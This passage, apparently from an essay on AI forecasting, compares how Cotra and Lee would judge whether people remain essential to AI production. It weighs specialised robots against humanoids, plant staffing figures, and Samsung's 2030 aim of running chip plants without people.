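Cotra and Lee would interpret the spread of specialised machines differently. Cotra would count any fall in the number of tasks that people do in AI production as progress, whatever kind of machine took over. Lee sees humanoids as the main warning sign, because they could eventually replace the person who carries parts or fixes a machine. If specialised robots improved quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would expect people to remain essential. Staffing figures for whole plants would help to show whether people were still essential, provided the figures included outside repair crews.

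Samsung aims to run its chip plants without people by 2030, which will be an early test. If the plants then run for months without maintenance staff, Lee's estimate of less than 10% within twenty years will look much too low. If technicians still have to open the machines every day, only six years will remain before Cotra's date of 2036 to automate that work, along with the mines, power plants and suppliers.
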